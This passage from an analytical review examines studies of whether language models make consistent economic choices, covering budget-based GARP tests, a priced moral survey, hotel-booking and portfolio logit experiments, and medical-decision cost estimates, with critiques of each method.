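Even if the figures are sound, they don't directly contradict the other studies, because neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested o1-mini or the same expert roles. Wen also started new conversation threads to remove the influence of earlier context. If that meant a new thread for every budget, the agents had no earlier answers to copy, which might explain why even the basic agent had so many violations.

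The null results deserve more weight. Wang and colleagues compared each persona with the same model in the same task, and chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 0.01 if the scores varied as little as GPT-3.5's had. The smallest gap between Wen's experts and basic agents is 0.55. Wang's study would easily have detected an effect close to that size for the mathematician and the other occupations. Some expert roles may still reduce consistency in some models, but Wen's study isn't good evidence that they do.

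### Newer models

These experiments tested models that developers have since replaced. No published budget test of this kind seems to cover the GPT-5 or GPT-6 models, recent versions of Claude or Gemini, or DeepSeek V4. Andrews's August 2026 list of existing GARP tests of language models doesn't include one either.

*PyGAAMAS*, a software project that tests how programs based on language models behave in social situations, covers more models than the other budget experiments. In its investment task, eight models divided 100 points between two assets in 25 rounds, with 30 runs each at temperature 0. GPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 and the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a perfect CCEI of 1. Qwen3, Mistral-Small and Mixtral came next. Llama 3 scored between 0.20 and 0.74, and another version of DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.15 and 0.83.

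These scores aren't comparable with the others because, according to its description, the project uses the return on each point as its price and the points as the quantities. Suppose an investor puts all 100 points on the asset that pays more, with returns of 0.80 and 0.20 in one round and 0.20 and 0.80 in another. The bundles are then (100, 0) and (0, 100). Each costs 80 in its own round but would have cost 20 in the other, so the CCEI is 0.25. An investor who always splits the points equally scores 1. With the usual method, both investors would score 1.

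If the project's code follows its description, a model may have scored low only because it moved its points toward the better asset, or scored perfectly because it gave the same split in every round, whatever the returns. The results therefore can't show whether GPT-4.5 was more consistent than Llama 3, or whether larger models generally do better.

An experiment without budgets gives better evidence about capability. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.4, choose between pairs of tasks and then start the one they picked. They measured how often three options formed a cycle, with the first preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. More capable models had fewer cycles. This fits the gap between large and small models on budgets, although choosing a task involves no prices and much less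 arithmetic. Several models also tended to favor an option because of its position in the prompt, and the researchers had to adjust for this when estimating preferences.

Irrelevant details can still sway newer models. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026) reports an investment experiment on eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Cues unrelated to the payoffs changed the models' recommendations, even though their probability estimates stayed close to the correct values.

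How the question is asked still affects the answers. A 2026 experiment made 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro to look for preference reversals, a well-known inconsistency in people. In separate conversations, the models chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, and set a selling price for each gamble. They often chose the likely prize but put a higher price on the unlikely one. With the main wording, choices and prices disagreed 48.4 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 percent at the highest. Perfect agreement would give 0 percent, and coin flips would give 50. For every model, choices and prices disagreed less often at its highest setting than at its lowest. Random variation between conversations can't explain all of the disagreement, because at least 27.1 percentage points would remain at the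 highest settings however the answers were paired. A model could have this inconsistency and still score 1 on a budget test, which compares only answers to the same kind of question.

Repeating the standard budget test on the newest models might reveal little, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 already averaged 1.000 in the risk domain. Andrews notes that the original experiment had only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that data for richer tests are much easier to collect from models than from people. A test with more goods and budgets might separate models that now tie at the top of the scale.

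## Can the same test be applied to a model's answers on moral questions?

The experiments described so far asked models to divide money or food. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, adapted the budget test to moral opinions. Seror asked roughly forty models how much they agreed with five moral statements, then asked again 160 times with restricted sets of answers. Seror concludes that at least one model from each provider behaved as if it were approximately maximizing a utility function over moral positions. The method is ingenious, but the scores provide little support for that conclusion.

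### When more is not better

An ordinary budget test assumes that more of either good is always better, but a higher answer on a survey scale isn't always better. Someone whose honest answer on a scale from 0 to 5 is 3 doesn't want to move up to 5. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, meaning that there is an ideal answer and moving toward it never makes the respondent worse off.

Seror's solution is the priced survey method. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2024) gives its theory. The respondent first answers freely, which gives a stated ideal. The researcher then picks a corner of the answer space, such as 0 on one question and 10 on the other, and measures every answer by its distance from that corner. Each unit of distance has a price, and the respondent may give only answers whose total cost equals a fixed budget.

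If the budget is small enough, the line of permitted answers runs between the corner and the ideal. Moving away from the corner then generally means moving toward the ideal, so the researcher can treat distance from the corner as a good. The chosen answer counts as revealed preferred to any answer that would have cost no more. The researcher repeats the survey with other corners and prices, then checks whether the whole set of choices satisfies GARP.

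Suppose there are two questions with answers from 0 to 10, and both prices are 1. In round 1 the corner is (0, 0) and the budget is 8, so the two answers must add up to 8. In round 2 the corner is (10, 0) and the budget is 6. An answer of 7 to the first question is now 3 units from the corner, so (7, 3) costs 3 + 3 = 6. Two respondents each choose the permitted answer closest to their ideal:

| Ideal | Round 1 choice | Its cost in round 2 (budget 6) | Round 2 choice | Its cost in round 1 (budget 8) | Result |
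|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | (5, 3) | 8 | (7, 3) | 10 | No contradiction |
| (6, 0) | (7, 1) | 4 | (5, 1) | 6 | Contradiction, CCEI 0.75 |

The respondent with the ideal (6, 0) has preferences just as settled as the other's, but she fails the test. Her ideal would have cost 6 in round 1 and 4 in round 2, less than the budget both times. The budget lines therefore lie beyond her ideal, and the test wrongly implies that she prefers (7, 1) to every cheaper answer, including her ideal.

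In a survey of 469 French respondents about policy priorities, Seror reduced this risk by fitting the budgets to each person. The budget was 4 less than the cost of the person's stated answer, with a minimum of 3. The July 2026 version of the theory goes further and lets the ideal lie on either side of the line. For each candidate ideal, it reverses the direction of "better" in a round where necessary, then checks for contradictory loops. The respondent with the ideal (6, 0) passes this version. Passing is necessary for single-peaked preferences but doesn't prove them.

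The same version drops the CCEI. Computing that index requires shrinking each budget toward a fixed origin, and Seror points out that budgets anchored at different corners have no common origin. The French survey instead uses the Houtman-Maks index, the largest share of rounds that fit a single ideal. It averaged 0.82, or between 15 and 16 of 19 rounds. The moral experiment predates the July 2026 version and uses the CCEI and the original form of GARP.

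### Five statements, 161 rounds

Seror ran the moral experiment between October 20 and 25, 2024. The models rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each began "It is morally acceptable" and went on to one of these:

- to withhold the truth if this prevents emotional harm
- for machines to make morally significant decisions without human intervention if they are more efficient
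- to use personal data without consent if society benefits significantly
- to accept some risk of harm to a few people if this saves many lives
- to restrict individual autonomy if this improves overall welfare

In the first round, the models could give any answers. The other 160 rounds covered all 32 corners of the answer space, which are the combinations of 0s and 5s on the five questions. Seror used five sets of prices at each corner. Every set priced one question at 2 per unit and the others at 1, and the budget was always 12.

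Because models make arithmetic mistakes, Seror listed 100 permitted options in each prompt. Each option was a full set of five answers, and the model replied with an option number. Seror drew the options at random from the whole-number answers on the line. A complete line contains 521 of these, so the list would include a model's favorite less than one time in five. Seror acknowledges that this can force a model into contradictions, and therefore prefers a comparison with random choice to a strict pass-or-fail test.

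Some models refused to answer, and Seror left a round empty after three failed attempts. Other models gave answers that showed little sign of a preference. Mistral Medium once picked option 11 and added, "This is just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences." Several models chose option 1 in all 160 rounds, which amounts to choosing at random because the options were in random order.

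### Seven models beat random choice

For each model, Seror generated 1,000 sets of random choices from the lists that the model had seen. A model passed at the 5 percent level if no more than 5 percent of these sets had a CCEI as high as its own. Seven did:

| Model | CCEI | Random sets scoring at least as high | Rounds answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024 experimental version) | 0.417 | 0.6% | 133 |
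| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.400 | 0.8% | 138 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024 preview) | 0.400 | 2.0% | 160 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.389 | 3.5% | 160 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 0.385 | 4.1% | 160 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.333 | 4.5% | 149 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.385 | 4.9% | 160 |

Mistral Large and the standard Gemini 1.5 Flash passed only at the 10 percent level. The models that failed include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemma 2, Qwen2 and several smaller Mistral models. Seror counts 39 models in total, but the results list only 37. Just under a fifth passed on either count.

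Even the highest of these scores, 0.417, is low. It means that the contradictions disappear only when an answer must have cost less than about 42 percent of the budget to count as rejected. The best models were more consistent than the random choosers, which typically scored about 0.3, but they were not close to fully consistent, so Seror's description of them as "nearly optimizing" is generous.

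Seven models passed, which is more than chance would usually produce, since only about two of 37 random choosers would pass at this level. But five models, including Claude 3 Haiku and the largest Llama 3.2, scored so low that more than 95 percent of the random sets did at least as well, and that is also more than chance would usually produce. As a group, the models were not simply random, but some scored higher than random choosers would and others scored lower.

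The list also accidentally includes some models twice, under different names. In October 2024, OpenAI's "gpt-4" was another name for "gpt-4-0613", yet one scored 0.200, worse than almost all the random sets, and the other 0.333, better than about three quarters of them. Similarly, "gpt-4-turbo-preview" was another name for the January 2024 preview, which passed with 0.400 under its own name but failed with 0.357 under this one. A single run of this survey is evidently a poor guide to how the same model would do on another.

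Most of the published scores are also impossible under the described design. The prices and answers are whole numbers and every permitted answer costs 12, so a CCEI must be a multiple of one twelfth, such as 0.333 or 0.417, but 27 of the 37 scores are not. Either the option lists or the calculation must have differed from the description. The comparison with the random sets may still be fair if they went through the same procedure, but the scores themselves can't be relied on.

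### Neutral views, or noise?

For the seven models that passed, Seror estimated a utility function that falls as the answers move away from the ideal:

U = −½ Σ a_s (q_s − b_s)²,

where q_s is the answer to question s, b_s is the ideal answer and a_s is the importance of the question. The estimates are the values that best predict the choices. Seror calls them secondary, because no model satisfied GARP and so no utility function of this kind fully explains any model's answers.

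The estimated ideals range from 2.20 to 3.06 and average 2.54, close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5. The importance weights, which add up to 1 for each model, range from 0.14 to 0.25. GPT-4 Turbo differs slightly from the other models, with ideals of 3.05 for withholding the truth and 3.06 for accepting risk to a few people. Seror sees a hint of utilitarianism in these two values, and describes the models' moral reasoning as highly uniform overall.

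Random answers would give much the same estimates. Because the design covers every corner equally and treats the five questions alike, a random chooser's estimated ideal on each question should be near 2.5, the middle of the scale, and the questions should get about equal weight, near 0.20 each. Since these models scored only modestly above random choosers, estimates close to those values are weak evidence that the models hold neutral views.

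The French survey shows a related effect in people. When respondents answered freely, 14 percent gave the maximum answer to one question and 17 percent to the other, but the same type of utility function placed almost none of their ideals at the ends of the scale. Seror explains that an ideal inside the scale can fit answers that vary between rounds, while one at the very end predicts almost the same answer every time.

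This also matters for the paper's finding that models understate their agreement with using data without consent, restricting autonomy and letting machines decide. Seror infers this by comparing the models' free answers with their estimated ideals. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, answered 0 to every question in the free round, but its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. The model may have understated its agreement, as Seror suggests. But if noise pulls the estimates toward the middle, any model that disagrees with a statement in the free round will seem to be understating its agreement.

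### The similarity network

Seror also asked whether the seven models shared a moral outlook. Models counted as the same type if a single utility function could roughly explain their pooled choices. Seror drew 20 rounds from each model and looked for the largest group whose pooled choices had a CCEI of at least 0.333, the lowest score among the seven. Seror then set that group aside and looked for the next largest among the remaining models, continuing until every model had a group. Seror repeated this on 500 random draws. The similarity of two models is the share of draws in which they fell into the same group.

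In the latest version of the paper, similarities range from 24 percent, for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2 1B, to 48 percent among Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen1.5. Seror built a network by linking any two models whose similarity was above a threshold. At a threshold of 25 percent, all the models except Llama 3.2 1B were linked to one another. At 35 percent, Claude, Gemini and Qwen1.5 were still linked to each other, Mixtral was linked only to Claude, and GPT-4 Turbo only to Gemini. Seror concludes that the models share a core of moral principles, a common "moral DNA", and that the Llama models are the outliers.

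A link at 25 percent is weak evidence of a shared core, because two linked models can be in different groups three times out of four. The grouping standard was also lenient. A pair of models contributes only 40 choices to a draw, and random choices score higher when there are fewer of them, so even two random choosers might often have landed in the same group. Without a comparison to random choosers, we can't tell whether 48 percent is high.

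The results also changed greatly between versions. In December 2024, Seror reported similarities of 59 to 76 percent, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the outlier, but the later version places that model among the most closely connected. Seror (2025) has since developed the method in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, using the grocery purchases of 480 US households. In the June 2026 version of that paper, Seror warns that the similarity of any pair depends on the rule for forming groups, and so can't be defended as a distance between them. The finding about which language models think alike rests on pairwise similarities of this kind. Broader patterns in the household data, such as the main dimension along which the households differed, held up under different rules.

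### An easy way to pass

Earlier experiments showed that a chooser can satisfy GARP by following a simple rule. In the moral survey, a model can score well just by avoiding extreme answers. If it never picks an option containing a 0 or a 5, each of its answers is at least one unit from either end of the scale. The five prices add up to 6, so its choice in any round would have cost at least 6, or half the budget, in every other round. Its CCEI therefore can't fall below 0.50, even if it picks at random among the moderate options.

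That would exceed all 37 published scores. It would also be easy, because 86 of the 521 answers on each line contain no 0 or 5, and a random list of 100 would almost certainly include several of them. In the design as Seror describes it, the short lists therefore can't explain why the scores stayed below 0.50. A high score could reflect only a habit of choosing middling numbers, regardless of the statements' content.

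A control experiment could test whether a model is responding to the moral content or preferring middling numbers. The researcher would keep the same lists of numbers but replace the moral statements with unrelated ones, or reverse a statement so that agreement became disagreement. The model's choices should change with the meaning only if it is responding to the moral content.

A model with strong views faces the opposite problem, because the budget is always 12 instead of depending on the model's stated answer. Reaching an ideal of 2.5 on every question would take a budget of 15 from every corner, more than the 12 available, so all the lines lie on the correct side of it. But if a model's true ideal is 0 on every question, 60 of the 160 lines lie on the wrong side, as happened with the respondent whose ideal was (6, 0). Such a model could appear to contradict itself while following its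 principles perfectly. That respondent still scored 0.75, so this flaw alone is unlikely to explain scores around 0.3.

### Comparison with money and food

The raw scores of 0.17 to 0.42 shouldn't be compared directly with the near-perfect scores from money and food budgets, because this test is much harder to pass. It has 12,720 pairs of choices that might contradict each other instead of 300, and five questions instead of two goods. Random choosers averaged about 0.72 in the experiment by Chen and colleagues but only about 0.3 here.

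It is fairer to compare each model with random choosers on the same test. GPT-4o was almost perfectly consistent on Wang and colleagues' money budgets, but in the moral survey about 30 percent of the random sets did at least as well. Llama 3.1 8B also scored well above chance on money when it could name its own allocation, but 83 percent of the random sets equaled or beat it in the moral survey. Consistency in dividing money evidently didn't carry over to this survey.

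The lower scores may be due to the format of Seror's prompts rather than their moral content. A model can divide money with a simple formula, but it had no such shortcut for Seror's prompts, which contained 500 numbers in random order. Even a list of 11 options lowered GPT-3.5's scores.

### From survey answers to conduct

The prices in this survey are only a rule about which answers a respondent may combine, and no one's privacy or safety depends on the option chosen. The French respondents received no payment for their choices. Seror argues that a survey has no correct answer to reward, and that paying people for consistency would encourage the behavior the test is supposed to measure. Without payment, a low score might reflect either unsettled views or a lack of effort, a drawback Seror accepts.

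The statements are also abstract. A model could agree that data should never be used without consent and then use data without consent when a task required it. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) notes that surveys of opinions on abstract rules assume that the respondent has agency, and uses hypothetical situations instead. These situations are still only text, but they specify an action.

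Seror claims only that some models' answers fit the pattern we would expect if a stable set of moral principles had roughly guided them, not that such principles produced the answers. The study doesn't test whether the estimated ideals predict what a model does outside the survey. The result for Llama 3.2 1B is discouraging because the model passed the consistency test even though its free answers were far from its estimated ideals. If the ideals don't match a model's direct answers to the same five questions, we have little reason to expect them to predict its behavior.

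## Do models choose consistently among priced products and other menus?

The models Seror tested picked from lists of survey answers with artificial prices. In other recent experiments, models pick a hotel room, an investment or a diagnosis from a short menu. These tasks resemble real work more than dividing 100 points does, and some of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are newer than those in the budget experiments. The results also show how strongly a model responds to price. When the wording stays the same, the more capable models mostly make a stable trade-off between price and quality, or between risk and return. Rewording the task often changes that trade-off, and the order of the options affects many models' choices.

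### The random utility model

Most of these studies rely on random utility theory. As Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, explain, the theory splits an option's utility into a systematic part and an error. The systematic part, V, depends on the option's known features, and the error covers everything else that affects the choice. The chooser takes the option with the highest total. For a hotel room, V might be

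V = b × price + g × review score,

where b is the price coefficient, which is normally negative. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of choosing room A over room B is

P(A) = exp(V_A) / [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)].

Economists call this the logit model. The probability depends only on the gap between V_A and V_B. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Researchers estimate the coefficients by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable.

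Willingness to pay is the price increase that cancels out the benefit of a better feature. Suppose each extra dollar lowers V by 0.02 and free breakfast raises it by 0.6. Willingness to pay for breakfast is then 0.6 / 0.02, or 30 dollars. If the room with breakfast costs 30 dollars more than an otherwise identical one, the chooser takes it half the time. If it costs 80 dollars more, its V is 1 lower than the other room's, and the chooser takes it 27 percent of the time.

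Doubling both coefficients would leave willingness to pay at 30 dollars, but the chooser would take the room that costs 80 dollars more only 12 percent of the time. The ratio of the coefficients measures the trade-off, and their size measures how reliably the chooser follows it.

This differs from a GARP test. In a budget experiment, prices only determine which bundles the subject can afford, whereas here price is one of the features that affect utility. A GARP test also checks whether any well-behaved utility function could explain the choices, while researchers using a logit model assume a particular formula for utility and estimate the coefficients that fit best. Contradictory choices count as errors, so this method can usually produce coefficients even for an inconsistent chooser. Researchers therefore also report a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features don't help to predict the choices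 and 1 if they predict them perfectly.

A model can choose consistently and still fit the formula poorly. At temperature 0, chance has little effect on a model's answers, so the errors mostly reflect whatever the formula leaves out. For example, a formula with a constant effect per dollar would poorly fit a model that consistently ignored prices below 200 dollars and avoided anything above. Perfect consistency can also make a finite estimate impossible. If a model always takes the cheapest room, increasing the price coefficient always improves the fit.

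### Hotel bookings by 28 models

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models from eight developers book hotel rooms in New York City. The menus used 179 real hotels, priced from $45 to $1,650 a night, and described each by ten features, including star rating, neighborhood, review score and price. Each time a hotel appeared, Kireyev drew a new price from its usual range and varied several other features. Half of the 3,600 menus had two hotels and half had three. The models saw the menus in both orders and answered with a single letter, at temperature 0. The prompt didn't mention a budget or the guest's preferences.

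In one menu, a three-star hotel with a review score of 8.0 cost $148, and a four-star hotel with a score of 8.2 cost $281. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper hotel, while Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4 Mini chose the higher-rated one.

Five small models chose the first hotel listed 88 to 100 percent of the time. Kireyev detected this by showing each menu in both orders. Otherwise, the models would have looked perfectly consistent. One of the five, Llama-3.1-8B, had scored well on Wang and colleagues' open-ended money budgets. Kireyev excluded all five and estimated preferences for the other 23 models.

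The main estimates use the logarithm of the price, so a 10 percent increase has the same effect on a cheap room as on an expensive one. If two rooms are otherwise identical but one costs twice as much, the odds of choosing it are 2 raised to the power of the price coefficient. The third column below converts these odds into probabilities:

| Model | Price coefficient | Chance of booking the same room at twice the price | Willingness to pay for one review point |
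|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.02 | 1% | $107 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −5.71 | 2% | $68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.75 | 4% | $139 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −4.56 | 4% | $222 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −2.47 | 15% | $500 |
| Phi-4 Mini | −0.76 | 37% | $1,071 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | −0.40 | 43% | $511 |

The price coefficient in the hotel task is more informative than the price response in the budget experiments, because the price response can be −1 even for a program that ignores the returns. In the hotel task, a model that ignores prices has a coefficient near 0, as Gemma 3 1B and Phi-2 did.

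Price can also affect a choice by suggesting quality. GPT-5.4 Nano preferred rooms in the second-cheapest tenth of prices to those in the cheapest tenth, with other features held equal. The formula always treats a lower price as better, so it doesn't capture this pattern.

To calculate willingness to pay for one point on the ten-point review scale at a price of 250 dollars a night, Kireyev divided the review coefficient by the absolute value of the price coefficient and multiplied by 250. This is the rate at which the model trades a small improvement in reviews for money, scaled up to a full point. For a whole point, the formula implies about 134 dollars for GPT-5.4 and nearly 18,000 dollars for Phi-4 Mini, far more than any room in the experiment cost. The dollar figures are therefore more useful for ranking the models than as literal amounts. The ranking hardly changes if each dollar is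 assumed to have a constant effect, though the ratio of the highest value to the lowest grows from 16 to 31.

The differences between models affected how much they spent. On the same two-hotel menus, GPT-5.4's bookings averaged $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini's averaged $393.

Earlier studies of human bookings and hotel prices put the value of a review point at between zero and about 61 dollars on a 250-dollar room. For the 20 models with precise estimates, the median value was 269 dollars. One possible reason for the difference is that models aren't spending their own money. But the human studies used different methods, and no one has given these menus to people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

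More capable models had larger price coefficients and higher pseudo-R² values. Scores on a public capability index had a correlation of 0.63 with pseudo-R² but no significant correlation with willingness to pay. This fits the earlier evidence that larger models are more consistent and suggests that capability doesn't determine which trade-off a model makes. Even the three GPT-5.4 models differed almost fivefold in how much they would pay for a review point.

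The best evidence that the estimates describe real preferences is that they predict choices in a new task better than chance. Kireyev used the coefficients from two-hotel menus to predict what five models would choose from menus of five hotels. The predictions were right 42 to 52 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

The amounts were less stable when the prompt changed. Kireyev tested four prompt changes on six models, and the models' ranking by willingness to pay stayed broadly the same. But when the prompt let Phi-4 Mini reason before answering, the amount it would pay for an extra review point fell from $1,020 to $147. Telling the models to book for a value-conscious client made all six willing to pay more for better reviews, with Gemma 2 9B's figure rising from $70 to $215. The models may have taken "value-conscious" to mean caring about quality as well as price.

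### Would a model pay extra for a view?

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) took its menus from a 2015 study of hotel guests in Hong Kong, which provided human valuations of the same features. A room had a city or harbor view, was on one of three floors, and might come with club access, alcohol in the free minibar, a smartphone or free cancellation. It cost between 1,600 and 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night. These features and prices allow 480 different rooms, which the researchers paired at random to make 240 choices between two rooms. The prompt told the model to decide on behalf of a user.

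They also tried four smaller models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Haiku, but left them out of the results. These models' choices fitted the formula poorly, depended on the order of the options, or implied a preference for higher prices. For the three remaining models, the average pseudo-R² was 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their willingness to pay, in Hong Kong dollars, was:

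| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Alcohol in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |

For Gemini, club access raised V by about 19.9, and each Hong Kong dollar lowered it by about 0.0234. Dividing the first number by the second gives the club figure of roughly HK$849. With a gap in V that large, Gemini would almost always choose a room with club access over an otherwise identical room without it.

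All three models valued club access and free cancellation more than the guests did, and the view less. Some estimates are imprecise because each comes from only 240 choices. With the options in the opposite order, GPT-4o's valuation of the view rose from $116 to $365, while its valuation of a smartphone hardly changed.

Part of the high value the models placed on club access came from its description, which mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Without those details, the value fell by about half for all three models. Mentioning beautiful boats and sunsets in the description of the harbor view nearly doubled its value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this. But the longer descriptions also contained more information, and a person might reasonably pay more for a club that serves breakfast.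 To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would have to add words that add no information about the room.

The researchers also gave the models information about the user. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheaper room. That rule is perfectly consistent, but it meant the coefficients had no finite estimates. When the user was a business traveler whose company paid for everything, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to $92,562, because the model had almost stopped responding to price and the calculation divides by a price coefficient that was close to 0. Adding three past choices of expensive rooms made the price coefficient positive, so willingness to pay no longer had a sensible meaning.

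These shifts don't necessarily mean the preferences are unstable, since an assistant should spend more freely when someone's company pays for comfort. Order effects are harder to defend, because nothing about the rooms or the user has changed.

### Reading preferences from the model's scores

A language model assigns a probability to every option before it picks one, so estimating a logit model from single choices wastes information. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a language model chose between two diaper brands, one at a fixed price and the other at 16 different prices. With few runs, the language model's probabilities gave more accurate estimates of price sensitivity than its sampled answers did.

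In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios by replying with just "A" or "B". For the seven models with publicly available weights, they could also read the score z that the model gave each label before choosing.

When the answer is a single token, the choice has exactly the logit form. The sampling rule described earlier for GPT-3.5 makes probabilities proportional to exp(z/T) at temperature T, which is the logit formula with V equal to z/T. This is equivalent to adding random Gumbel noise, scaled by T, to each score z and picking the token with the highest total.

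To prove this, Buchanan and Foster start with the probability that token i has the highest total. For a given value ε of token i's noise, this is the product of the probabilities that each other token has a lower total. Averaging over all values of ε and substituting t = exp(−ε) gives the integral of exp(−Kt) from 0 to infinity, which equals 1/K. Here K is the sum of exp((z_j − z_i)/T) over all tokens j, so 1/K is the model's probability of selecting token i.

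The proof applies to any token a model writes, including the next word of a poem, so it doesn't show that the scores represent preferences. For that, the scores would have to depend on the portfolios in a stable way from one menu to another. Buchanan and Foster tested this with six diagnostics, using portfolios with expected returns of 2 to 18 percent and standard deviations (a measure of risk) of 10 to 55 percent:

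| Diagnostic | What a model must do to score 1 | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Reply only with labels on the menu | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Favor a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Favor A over C if it favors A over B and B over C | 0.857 | 1.000 |
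| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one is added | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Every model got a perfect score on monotonicity. The transitivity test is the closest to GARP, since both check for cycles. Eleven models scored at least 0.957 on it, and the lowest score was Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.857. These results are far better than the roughly 0.50 that coin flips would score on both measures, but they don't require sophisticated preferences, because always picking the portfolio with the higher return would earn a perfect score on both.

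The scoring partly explains the gap between the high and low rows. The monotonicity and transitivity scores depend only on which portfolio a model favors after averaging over both orders, while the reflexivity and independence scores depend on the exact odds. If adding a third portfolio changes the odds between two others by a factor of k, the independence score is 2/(1 + k). A change from 1,000:1 to 20,000:1 would score about 0.10, even though the model would almost always make the same choice.

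The independence measure penalizes models with strong preferences. Among the seven models whose scores the researchers could read, ranking them by how sharply those scores respond to the portfolios almost exactly reverses their ranking by independence. Gemma 4 responds most sharply and ranks lowest on independence, while Llama-3.1-8B responds least sharply and ranks highest. The pattern doesn't hold for the five proprietary models.

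Actual choices show more clearly how much order matters. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven models picked the same position after the portfolios swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better. It happened 14 percent of the time when one portfolio had a higher return and a higher risk, and 42 percent of the time when the two were about equally attractive. Position therefore acted mainly as a tie-breaker, which does little harm when the options really are close.

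Position bias can be stronger on complicated menus. Position determined 14 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's risk-return trade-offs, but in Kireyev's experiment the model chose the first hotel 88 percent of the time. This may be because ten features per hotel are harder to compare than two numbers per portfolio.

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the formula

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 6 percent with a standard deviation of 15, and another returns 14 percent with a standard deviation of 35. A model prefers the safer portfolio if its β is above 0.0069. Ministral 3, at 0.0114, would choose the safer one, and Qwen 3 8B, at 0.0031, would choose the riskier one.

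But rewording the question without changing the portfolios lowered Ministral's β to 0.0043, so it would now choose the riskier portfolio too. Presenting the options as a compact table lowered Llama-3.1-8B's β from 0.0091 to 0.0002, close to indifference to risk. Transitivity stayed at 0.89 or above for all seven models in every wording, so a consistency score from any one wording wouldn't have revealed these changes in β.

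The exact logit form also applies only to answers given without written reasoning. When Buchanan and Foster let four models write out their reasoning before answering, position affected the odds more in all four. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama-3.1-8B to adopt chosen levels of risk aversion, which suggests that developers can change a model's default level.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

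When the outcome is uncertain, a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. A model might diagnose an illness because it assigns the illness a high probability, or because it gives much more weight to avoiding a missed case than a false alarm. To separate beliefs from preferences, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, 2026) asked each model for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. The cases covered heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying.

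The researchers then used a logit model to find the penalties that best explained the decisions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The best policy is to diagnose the illness when p is above 0.5, rule it out when p is below 0.125, and defer in between. The researchers can estimate only the ratios between the penalties, because multiplying all of them by the same number leaves this policy unchanged.

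Yamin and colleagues measured consistency as the share of decisions that matched the best policy for a given set of costs. They compared the fitted costs with the costs that each model reported when asked:

| Model | Fitted costs | Self-reported costs | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% | 100% |
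| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 85% |

The self-reported costs described the models' decisions poorly. The comparison somewhat favors the fitted costs, since the researchers chose them to match these decisions, but this advantage can't easily explain a gap of 58 percentage points for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning.

The percentages don't measure how sensible the decisions were. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and a model that always defers can score 100 percent if the fitted penalty for deferring is low enough. Picking randomly among the three actions would match about a third of the time, but a better baseline would be to always pick the model's most common decision.

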